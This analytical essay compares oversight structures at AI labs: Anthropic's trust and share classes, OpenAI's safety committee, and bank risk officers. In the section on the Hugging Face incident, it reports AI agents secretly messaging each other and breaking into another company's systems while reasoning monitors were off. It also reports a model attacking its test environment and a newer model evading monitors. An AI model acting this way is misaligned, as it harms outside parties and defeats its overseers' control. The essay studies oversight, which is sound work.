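The directors said they dismissed Altman because they could no longer rely on what he told them, not to stop a particular model. Dismissal was a more proportionate remedy for that problem than it first appears. A board can order more tests or ask for a monthly safety report, but neither is much use if it distrusts the person who supplies the results. The old board might have done better with its own source of information, such as an internal auditor. An auditor could have discovered from the panel's records that approvals were missing, and the directors could then have shown documents to the staff.

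### A trust that chooses directors

Anthropic's investors and customers spent that weekend asking whether the same thing could happen there. According to Time, Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told them it could not. One reason was that the trust had no direct authority over management. An Anthropic spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee, and would not be able to even after it appointed most of the board. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it designed the trust, thought a similar crisis was still possible.

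Both were right. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust acts by electing and removing directors. To get a new chief executive, the trustees would have to persuade their directors to make the change or replace them with people who would. The directors also have their own legal duties, so they cannot simply carry out the trustees' wishes.

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The company created a special class of shares for the trustees, Class T, that let them elect more directors as time passed and the company raised more money. At the end of 2023 they could elect one of the five directors.

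In Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the lawyers who worked on the trust presented it as an addition to the public benefit corporation. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Twitter to illustrate the effect of that corporate form. Twitter's directors could hardly have refused Musk's very high offer, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could take such doubts into account, but the form alone does not make them do so. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think the form has little effect by itself. They find the trust more promising because it changes who picks the directors.

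### Who holds which votes

In October 2026 Anthropic filed its S-1, the document that a company must file in the United States before selling shares to the public. It divides the company's stock into five classes:

| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust, with a single share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | Founder LLC, the founders' joint company, with a single share | 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors |
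| A | Public investors, among others | One vote per share, together 49.9% on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on certain special matters |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | Generally none |

Class T, F and E shares carry no right to profits. The trust also has no general vote on other shareholder business, so its influence comes almost entirely from choosing directors.

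The board has seven seats, so a majority requires at least four directors. The founders' vote decides who fills the seats the trust doesn't control. Press accounts disagree about the seventh seat. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts it among the Class T seats but describes one of these as "trickier" than the rest. If the trust has only four seats, any restriction on one of them matters a great deal, because three directors could be outvoted every time.

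Each founder still in Founder LLC has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. With all seven present, four founders can direct 50.1% of the vote, enough to outvote all Class A shareholders combined. The founders also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, which brings their combined share of the vote above 50.1%. Issuing more stock does not dilute the Class F vote, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

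Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, his sister Daniela Amodei, are both founders. Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and does not need an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. Anthropic has also created a board safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

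Fortune reported in October 2026 that the founders' majority lapses once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. From then on, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so an outside buyer could not replace them all at one meeting. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but sees it as a body for good corporate governance with no particular focus on AI safety. The trustee appointment that Anthropic announced in January 2026 fits that description, in that the trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, praised the appointee's experience in law, governance and international affairs.

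### Changing or removing the trust

The people Anthropic's trust is meant to restrain have always had some power over it. Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority of stockholders could override the trust. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a LessWrong post, examined the voting thresholds in the company's older charter. After reading the charter, the post's author still held, in some form, all the concerns behind an earlier post that asked whether the trust was powerless.

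Some scholars consider this weakness a sensible precaution. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried, 2026) makes a comparison with an ice cream company. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board to guard the brand's social mission, and the two later fought in court. Fried, a Harvard law professor who was an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes discussed in the paper, argues that appointing such guardians is itself risky. That risk could explain why Anthropic gave a supermajority of its investors a "kill switch" to get rid of the trust. Trustees can be foolish or careless too, and if nobody could remove them, investors would have reason to stay away. According to Fortune (2026), the paper judges Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, although neither resolves the conflict between mission and investors.

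That analysis dates from May and describes the arrangements before the share offering. The trust's power has no end date under the new structure, but the company can still amend it. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees support them. The employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, and those votes expire along with the founders' special share. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Class T stock disappears or passes to somebody else. The directors would then still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose, but the people choosing them might not care about it.

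Roberto Tallarita, a corporate law scholar at Harvard, objects that founders and shareholders could neutralise the trust. In an interview for *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), Tallarita discussed what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. The objection is strongest in that situation. Suppose the trustees want to delay a very profitable model and the founders do not. If the founders can win over enough employees, they do not need to persuade the trustees. They may not even need to hold the vote, since trustees who expect to lose may not press the matter.

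Anthropic argues that the founders are themselves a safeguard. In an early version of the filing, described in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, the company calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Their majority makes hostile takeovers harder and spreads control among seven people instead of leaving it with one chief executive. They have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Anthropic warns investors that the structure may lead to decisions that hurt its financial results even in the long term. It says it needs the power to amend the arrangements because circumstances may change.

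This case is reasonable if the main danger comes from outside investors, since neither the trustees nor the founders depend on them for their positions. It is weaker if the danger comes from the founders, who run the company, believe in its mission and have strong reasons to think humanity is better off if Anthropic stays ahead. The trust is most needed when they are wrong about that, but in a dispute with the trustees they would have more votes, better information and the loyalty of much of the staff.

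OpenAI's staff overturned the board by threatening to leave. Anthropic has given its employees a formal vote in overruling the trust, which might settle a similar dispute without destroying the company. Tying votes to charitable pledges favours employees who have promised to give money away, though their chosen charities would still gain from a higher share price. The trustees would also have to persuade people who work for the founders.

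### What dismissal can and cannot settle

Few disagreements about a release justify dismissing a chief executive. Suppose the directors expect a dismissal to prevent harm *B* if it lasts, and the chance that it lasts is *p*. The upheaval will do damage *C* to the company either way. If the dismissal fails, the directors also lose their seats, and with them future influence worth *L*. They should go ahead only if *pB* is greater than *C* + (1 − *p*)*L*. In a dispute over two more weeks of testing, *B* is usually small, but *C* and *L* are as large as they would be in a more serious dispute.

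The chief executive can also work out that the board will not dismiss them over a dispute about two weeks of testing, and so can win that dispute and the next one. Ten rushed releases could together create a serious risk even though none alone would justify a dismissal.

Anthropic's trust faces further delays because the trustees normally see a Risk Report only after it has been approved. If they objected, they would have to persuade their directors or find new ones, who would then have to study the problem and vote. By then, customers might have been using the model for weeks. The trustees can advise the board and management at any time, and they probably have most of their influence this way, but management may decline the advice.

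Directors can make a dismissal more likely to last. They can record specific incidents that they can later show to staff, choose a credible successor in advance and talk to the main supplier of computing power before it makes the chief executive an offer. These steps make a leak more likely, which OpenAI's directors feared. Directors also need some support among the senior researchers, because a board that nobody in the company trusts will lose a contest for their loyalty.

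Outside rules could make it harder for a dismissed chief executive to rebuild the company elsewhere. McDonnell and Rozenshtein discuss letting only companies with an approved governance structure develop advanced AI. If such a rule had applied in 2023 and Microsoft had not qualified, its offer to Altman would have been worth much less. McDonnell and Rozenshtein also suggest that the government could appoint one or a few directors, who would not depend on the company's investors for their seats. They cite evidence from Denmark, where foundations control many businesses. These firms generally perform about as well as ordinary ones, often with somewhat less risk and more stability, but few are likely to have faced a competitor ready to hire nearly all their staff over a weekend.

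For an ordinary release, directors need a smaller power than dismissing the chief executive, one they can use repeatedly, such as ordering a delay until they have seen the results of a particular test. A delay leaves the chief executive in the job and gives the staff no reason to revolt. The directors can also admit later that they were too cautious, which is much harder after a dismissal. OpenAI has since given a committee of its board the power to stop a release.

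## A board committee that can stop a release: OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, six months after the failed dismissal of Altman. At first the committee could only advise the full board, and it had 90 days to review the company's safety processes and make recommendations. Its first four members were Altman and the directors Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Paul Nakasone, a retired US general, joined in June. OpenAI (2024) announced that five senior technical staff would also sit on the committee, including the heads of security and of preparedness (testing models for dangerous capabilities). Altman and the technical managers were therefore helping to judge their own work.

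After the review, the board reorganized the committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes an independent group of four directors, without Altman. Zico Kolter, director of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed on. The company's leaders brief the committee on the safety tests for each major release. Together with the full board, the committee can delay a release until the company has addressed the committee's concerns. One of the first models it reviewed was o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering.

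### The terms set by two attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, partly to make it easier to raise money. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The plan depended on the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, they obtained 20 concessions before letting it go ahead.

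The most far-reaching one requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, benefits all of humanity. Shareholders would therefore have little ground for complaint if the directors gave up revenue by holding back an unsafe model.

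Under this rule, a director might still approve a risky release for the sake of the mission, believing that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals. OpenAI's Charter, which the company must publish under the agreements, gives some protection against this reasoning. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, and to help it instead, so the mission does not require OpenAI to get there first.

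Other terms protect the committee. It belongs to the nonprofit and has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can order the company to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release. Its chair may sit only on the nonprofit's board but can attend every meeting of the company's board. The company must also give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge.

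Kolter thought the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, as O'Brien (2025) reported in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*. The main change is that two state officials can now hold OpenAI to them. Before, the board could have weakened the committee with a vote. Doing so now would break a promise to the officials, who are entitled to regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders and can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

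The public does not know how far the committee's approval right extends. OpenAI has not published the contract or board resolution that defines the committee's authority, nor has it explained what it counts as a safety and security issue. The release of a new model clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether the committee would have a say in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which Not For Private Gain asks about, or in a decision to spend less computing power on monitoring.

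### How a release reaches the committee

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: helping make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research itself. Before a release, staff run automated tests in each area. They use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests and give it the best available tools, so the results come close to what a determined attacker could achieve. They then submit a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff from different parts of the company.

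The group decides whether the model has reached the High or Critical threshold in any area. It can ask for deeper tests, for example by outside experts. If the model has reached a threshold, the group also gets a Safeguards Report, which covers how the model could still cause severe harm, how well each protection works and how much risk remains. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stronger safeguards.

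The chief executive, or a person they designate, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. That person can also decide without waiting for the Safety Advisory Group, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying. The Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports and review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The chair of the Safety Advisory Group makes any final decisions on the group's behalf. The company's leadership appoints both the chair and the members, who serve one-year terms, and the current framework no longer mentions consulting the board about these appointments. As Caputo pointed out, if the staff who test models see a risk and the group disagrees, the group can recommend doing nothing. The directors might never learn of the disagreement.

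OpenAI can also lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It must acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The decision goes through the chief executive as usual, and OpenAI's framework, unlike Anthropic's policy, does not require the board to approve it.

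The April 2025 framework is out of date. It describes a single board, although OpenAI now has two, and omits the committee's contractual right to halt a release. OpenAI began rewriting it in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The old version still seemed to be current in early December. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to meet new legal requirements, does not replace it.

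OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company also now writes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. However, OpenAI says only that its conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee, so outsiders cannot tell which reviews have to reach the directors.

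### Two formal requests for delay

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever held up a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said that on many other occasions its requests for information or more data before its final review had also delayed models, and that nobody had pushed back.

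This is good evidence that the committee has used its power without the upheaval of 2023. Its requests for data may matter more than the formal delays, because the committee can make them without accusing anyone of being reckless, and management can respond by doing the missing work.

The effect of the delays is harder to judge. Not For Private Gain notes that Kolter's testimony leaves open when and why the committee stepped in. The delays could have been anything from a week's pause to finish paperwork to three months spent rebuilding a safeguard. Management's lack of resistance could mean that it respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything expensive.

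### The Hugging Face incident: who knew what, and when

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test of their hacking ability. An agent is a running copy of a model that works through a task in many steps, largely unsupervised. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged messages, and around 700 of them joined the attack. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from Not For Private Gain.

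| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first message for other agents | Apparently nobody |
| Late May | Staff notice the messages and forbidden internet access | One internal team |
| 27 June | Staff connect suspicious activity with a hacking test, but advise that stopping it "was not required" | The staff who responded |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity brings down an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident | The security team and the leaders of the response, who did not know about the messages |
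| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests | The same people |
| 11 July | Agents gain access to Hugging Face's systems | Apparently nobody |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly reports a break-in | Nobody had yet connected it with OpenAI's models |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and find the connection | The security team |
| 21 July | OpenAI informs Hugging Face and the public | The committee, which oversees the review |

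OpenAI had about six weeks between the first sighting and the break-in. The team that saw the messages in late May had the most important evidence, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not have it when they fixed the immediate fault and let the tests continue. If the warning did not reach those leaders, it probably did not reach a committee of part-time directors either. It is not public whether anyone told the committee about the earlier problems.

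The power to halt a release would not have helped because, according to OpenAI (2026), the most capable model involved was a research prototype that it had never intended to release. The committee also oversees model development, so it could have asked about the tests, but only if someone had first given it a reason to.

The committee could also have asked a more general question, such as which internal uses of the company's models had no monitoring. OpenAI had publicly stressed the importance of monitoring models used inside the company, but it later acknowledged that the monitors that read the models' written reasoning had not been running on these tests. A director could have asked about such gaps without knowing how the agents got out. The answer might have been wrong, as it would have been at Anthropic during the eleven months when its filters were off on contractors' platforms.

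After the incident, OpenAI regularly briefed the committee on new restrictions and how much they slowed research. It also promised to present the results of the investigation to the committee and the Safety Advisory Group. On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation of the agents' behaviour.

In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Bonta called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. Bonta had signed the 2025 agreement, under which the committee was supposed to restrain such a culture.

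### The release of Astra

OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, six weeks after it disclosed the break-in. On 28 August it restarted the large training run it had been holding back. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed its earlier suspicion that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking ability, the first of its models to do so. It also judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release, and Astra came out two days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a staged launch, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying customers over the following days. Only a small group of trusted testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

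Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI should halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. When OpenAI wrote that rule, it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it did not do so in time. After its two-week pause in training, it continued smaller work under stricter controls and described its new safeguards in a series of announcements. Not For Private Gain argues that the company was improvising the standard just as it needed one.

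OpenAI can reply that it did slow down and specify safeguards, and that the framework does not say where it has to publish them. That may satisfy the framework's wording. But a standard is set in advance so that people decide how much safety is enough before they have a nearly finished product waiting, and by late August OpenAI no longer had that advantage.

The evidence on Astra was mixed. In tests of whether the models could be tricked into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also used the hardest tasks in the July evaluation to test whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)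 that an absence of failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and when testers told it to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI was relying on those monitors as a backup in case the model's training failed. Someone had to decide whether Astra's better behaviour in tests made up for the weaker monitoring.

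This is a suitable question for the committee, because more testing alone does not answer it. However, OpenAI mentioned neither the committee nor the Safety Advisory Group in its announcement of 1 September or in the safety overview it published with the model. The committee may have asked for the delay and the restricted access, or it may have heard a briefing and agreed with management's plan. Its role is equally unclear in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI later held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company was willing to wait in both cases, but outsiders cannot tell whether the committee would have forced a delay if management had wanted to go ahead.

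### A new member and the critics' objections

On 9 September the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and he joined hoping to change that. He wrote that his statement was not an endorsement of OpenAI's practices, and he urged outsiders to judge AI companies by behaviour and results they can verify. The committee is difficult to judge this way because it keeps its proceedings confidential.

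The appointment met one of the attorneys general's terms about six weeks before the deadline. OpenAI had a year to find a second director, besides Kolter, who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published in October 2026, calls this the bare minimum, because the other nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. As nonprofit directors they owe a duty to the mission, but as company directors they usually have to consider investors.

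In principle, the mission-only rule removes this conflict on safety matters, but the same person may discuss a share offering in the morning and decide in the afternoon whether to delay the model that investors are waiting for. Serving on both boards has an advantage, because these directors know the company's plans and do not have to persuade a second group to carry out the committee's decisions. But if the four earlier members all stayed on after Christiano joined, three of the committee's five members sit on both boards and can outvote the other two.

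Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Committee member D'Angelo runs Quora, a major OpenAI customer through its chatbot service Poe, and owns shares in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring agreement. These ties are a fair reason for concern, though D'Angelo was one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, also run companies that are OpenAI customers, but they do not appear to sit on the committee.

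The critics' complaint about staff seems more serious. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help oversee the company. The nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only in March, mostly to give away money and run general operations, and it still had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensured safety.

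Taylor's answer makes sense for research, since it would be wasteful for the nonprofit to build a second laboratory and the committee meets the company's safety staff regularly. But checking the staff's work takes far fewer people. Two or three engineers working for the committee could read the original test results, talk to the teams that ran the tests and report what the briefing left out. Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode, who later helped write the *Not For Private Gain* review, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff.

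The committee's sources of information inside the company may also have become less stable. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Three dismissed safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, later warned the committee and the Safety Advisory Group in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If staff are less willing to raise concerns with one another, directors who visit only occasionally are unlikely to hear those concerns.

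OpenAI answers its critics mainly by pointing to what it has changed. It now monitors frontier models in most settings, including every internal deployment where they use tools, and trains them without access to the live internet. It has also agreed to let four outside organisations examine some of its models and safeguards from inside the company. These are improvements to the company's own controls and to what outsiders can learn, but they do not show that the committee has more time or help than before.

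The agreements require OpenAI to publish an annual report on its progress towards its mission, and that report could clear up some of this. OpenAI had not published one by early September 2026, and the first was due about the end of October, a year after the restructuring. Not For Private Gain called for the report to cover how many people and how much money the committee has, when it has delayed a model, and what it had heard about the incidents before July. OpenAI could disclose this information without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

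### Three reviewers and one briefing

The committee's source of information matters more than its size, and a small calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose three reviewers examine every model before release, at first working independently. Each has a 70% chance of spotting a fatal flaw in a flawed model and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm about a sound one.

If any one of them can stop a release, a flawed model gets through only when all three miss the flaw. The chance of that is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, so they catch 97.3% of flawed models. But they also wrongly stop 27.1% of sound models, because the chance that none of them raises a false alarm is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%.

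If stopping a release takes a majority, at least two of the three reviewers have to spot the flaw. The chance that all three do is 0.7³, or 34.3%, and the chance that exactly two do is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%, so they stop a flawed model 78.4% of the time. They wrongly stop only 2.8% of sound models, by the same method.

The better rule depends on how common fatal flaws are and how much harm they do. If five models in every 100 are flawed, letting any one reviewer stop a release catches about one more flawed model than majority voting does, but also delays about 23 more sound ones. This is worthwhile if releasing one flawed model is worse than about 24 needless delays, as it clearly is when the flaw could kill thousands of people.

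Now suppose all three reviewers know only what management tells them in a shared briefing. The briefing reveals the flaw in 70% of fatally flawed models and wrongly suggests one in 10% of sound models. The reviewers always vote the same way, so under either rule they stop flawed and sound models at those same rates, as a single reviewer would.

Finally, suppose one reviewer also has a separate source of information as good as the briefing, while the other two have only the briefing.

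| What the reviewers rely on | Rule for stopping a release | Flawed models caught | Sound models stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent sources | Any one reviewer | 97.3% | 27.1% |
| Three independent sources | Majority | 78.4% | 2.8% |
| One shared briefing | Either rule | 70% | 10% |
| A briefing shared by two, and one separate source | Any one reviewer | 91% | 19% |
| A briefing shared by two, and one separate source | Majority | 70% | 10% |

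Under majority voting, the third reviewer's separate source makes no difference, because the two reviewers who share the briefing always outvote the third. It helps only if the third reviewer can stop a release alone or use what they know to change the others' minds.

Real directors bring different knowledge to the same briefing and can ask about things it leaves out, so a committee that shares one briefing will usually do somewhat better than a single reader. Christiano may well notice a weakness in a safety test that a retired general or a former company lawyer would miss. But expertise does not help with a fact that management itself has not heard, such as the messages that one team saw in late May.

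Christiano would also have to persuade at least two colleagues to win a vote on a committee of five. A lone dissenter may do better to ask for more data, since such requests have already delayed releases. OpenAI could formally let any member postpone a release for a few days to get an answer, and still require a majority vote for longer delays. A false alarm would then delay a release by days rather than months.

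## Risk officers and safety committees in banks and at Boeing

Anthropic's officer and OpenAI's committee are only two recent cases, so they cannot show how much safer an officer or a committee makes a company. Older industries provide more evidence. Many banks already had chief risk officers or risk committees when the financial crisis of 2007–08 hit them all at once, so researchers could compare how much each bank lost. Boeing rebuilt its board's oversight of safety after two fatal crashes, then had another serious accident.

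### Did banks with strong risk officers lose less?

A chief risk officer monitors risk across the whole bank. Traders and lenders earn bonuses from profits, so they may be tempted by bets that make a little money in most years and occasionally lose a great deal. These bets look like skill until the large loss comes. *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (Ellul, 2015) counts failures of governance and risk management among the recognised causes of the financial crisis.

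*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) studies 72 large US bank holding companies (companies that own banks) that held 78% of the assets in the US banking system at the end of 2007. It uses annual filings for 1994 to 2009 to build an index of how strong and independent each company's risk management was. Four of the index's six components describe the risk officer: whether the company had one, whether that person was an executive, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two describe whether any independent member of the board's risk committee had worked in finance and whether the committee met more often than average. Companies only have to publish the pay of their top five executives, so the paper estimates the officer's relative pay in about four-fifths of cases.

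They measured danger by tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 12 or 13 days. The average was 4.7%. A rise of one standard deviation in the index went with 5.4% lower tail risk the following year when they compared different banks, and 13.2% lower when they compared each bank with itself over time. Reductions of that size would bring the average loss on a very bad day down from 4.7% to about 4.4% or 4.1%.

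A bank one standard deviation higher on the index before the crisis also had 10.6% lower tail risk during it, fewer bad loans and higher profits. Ellul and Yerramilli advise great caution about the size of these effects. They found that strong risk management brought shareholders higher returns in the crisis years but made no detectable difference in normal years. A bank's investors therefore had little reason to demand a strong risk officer before the crisis, while there was still time to appoint one.

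### Whom the officer reports to

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) covers 372 US banks between July 2007 and December 2008. Having the risk officer on the bank's executive board made no clear difference to its share returns. For 85 mostly larger banks, the paper also has data on whom the officer reported to. After adjusting for size, capital and other features, estimated returns were about 24 percentage points higher where the officer reported to the board of directors, and about 28 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive. The average share return in this group was -26%.

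These effects are enormous, but their size is too uncertain to rely on. Only seven of the 85 officers reported to the board and six to the chief executive, so one or two unusual banks in either group could account for much of the difference. The direction is plausible, since a chief executive who wants growth may filter or ignore a subordinate's warnings, and Aebi and colleagues found the same pattern in the banks' profits.

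Their results for risk committees are less favorable. Banks with a committee did worse by about 31 points, but each additional meeting in 2006 was associated with an improvement of nearly five points. By these estimates, a committee had to meet six or seven times a year for its bank to do better than one without a committee, and the average committee met about four times. Perhaps some boards set up a committee mainly to look careful.

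Financial expertise and independence on the board did not reliably help either. Aebi and colleagues found that banks whose directors had more experience in finance did no better in the crisis, and in some comparisons did worse. Experienced directors may be more comfortable with risk. Among the studies they cite, Cornett and colleagues linked independent directors to better results at about 300 US banks, while Erkens and colleagues linked them to worse share returns at 296 financial firms in 30 countries. Returns were worse partly because independent boards raised more capital during the crisis. This cost existing shareholders money but made the firms safer for their creditors, so share returns are an imperfect measure of safety.

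Ellul and Yerramilli also tried to separate the officer's effect from the committee's. In the crisis, better oversight by the board's committee seemed to explain the lower tail risk and the smaller share of bad loans, while the officer's relative pay was more closely linked to profits. Over the longer period, neither alone predicted tail risk when they compared each bank with itself. The full index did, which suggests that a strong officer and an active committee work better together, though it does not show how.

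### Why cautious banks confuse the result

A bank that dislikes risk may both make safer loans and hire a powerful risk officer. It would then lose less in a crisis even if the officer did nothing.

Suppose there are 50 cautious banks, each of which loses 3% in a crisis, and 50 reckless ones, each of which loses 6%. Forty of the cautious banks and ten of the reckless ones have a strong risk officer, but the officers have no effect on losses. Banks with a strong officer still lose 3.6% on average and the others 5.4%, so a researcher who compared the two groups might conclude that strong officers cut losses by a third.

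A bank that plans to take large risks has more need of a strong risk officer, so it may be more likely to appoint one. Ellul and Yerramilli found higher scores on their index at banks with more derivatives trading and less capital. Across all years, the simple correlation between the index and tail risk was not statistically significant, and the link became clear only after they controlled for such differences.

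Comparing each bank with itself removes any fixed habit of caution, but a bank might become more cautious and strengthen its risk management at the same time. The study therefore used changes at other banks, which should not reflect this particular bank's attitude to risk. Many banks strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000, after a financial crisis in Russia and a change in US banking law. For each bank, the study took the average change among other banks of similar size and used it to predict the bank's own index in later years. The predicted index was still associated with lower tail risk. The method does not rule out every other explanation, because the new law could also have changed the business of similar-sized banks in similar ways. Aebi and colleagues had no valid method of this kind for their own data.

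Ellul and Yerramilli's results changed between drafts, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on any one result. Aebi and colleagues describe an earlier draft in which banks with stronger risk management held fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis. In the later version, this finding largely disappears once Ellul and Yerramilli account for the especially large holdings of the biggest banks. So strong risk management probably did some good, but it is not clear which decisions it changed.

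The banks that suffered most in the 1998 crisis had weaker risk management in the following years than other banks, and they did not strengthen it any faster. A crisis alone does not seem to persuade a company to give its risk officer more power.

### Britain's Senior Managers regime

Most of these officers answered only to their own bank. Britain made senior bankers answerable to regulators as well. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that bankers had escaped blame for the crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions, and that no one is held responsible unless responsibility rests with an individual.

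The Senior Managers regime has applied to banks since March 2016 and was later extended to insurers and most other financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the firm must draw up a map of how they all fit together. The firm must assign certain duties, such as making sure the whistleblowing system works, to a named person. The regime also covers the directors who chair the board and its audit, risk and pay committees. A regulator must approve each senior manager before they take up the post. Managers must take reasonable steps to control their part of the business. Regulators can act against those who don't, but a bad result alone is not an offence.

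The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, surveyed firms and senior managers for its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). It found that 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. Firms have an obvious reason to give their own regulator favourable answers, and the authority itself urged caution. Reid adds in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample covered less than 10% of the roughly 1,500 institutions under the regime.

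A separate survey of bank employees is somewhat more persuasive. The share who agreed that senior leaders in their organisation took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. However, there was no comparison group, and the range of employees surveyed was widening.

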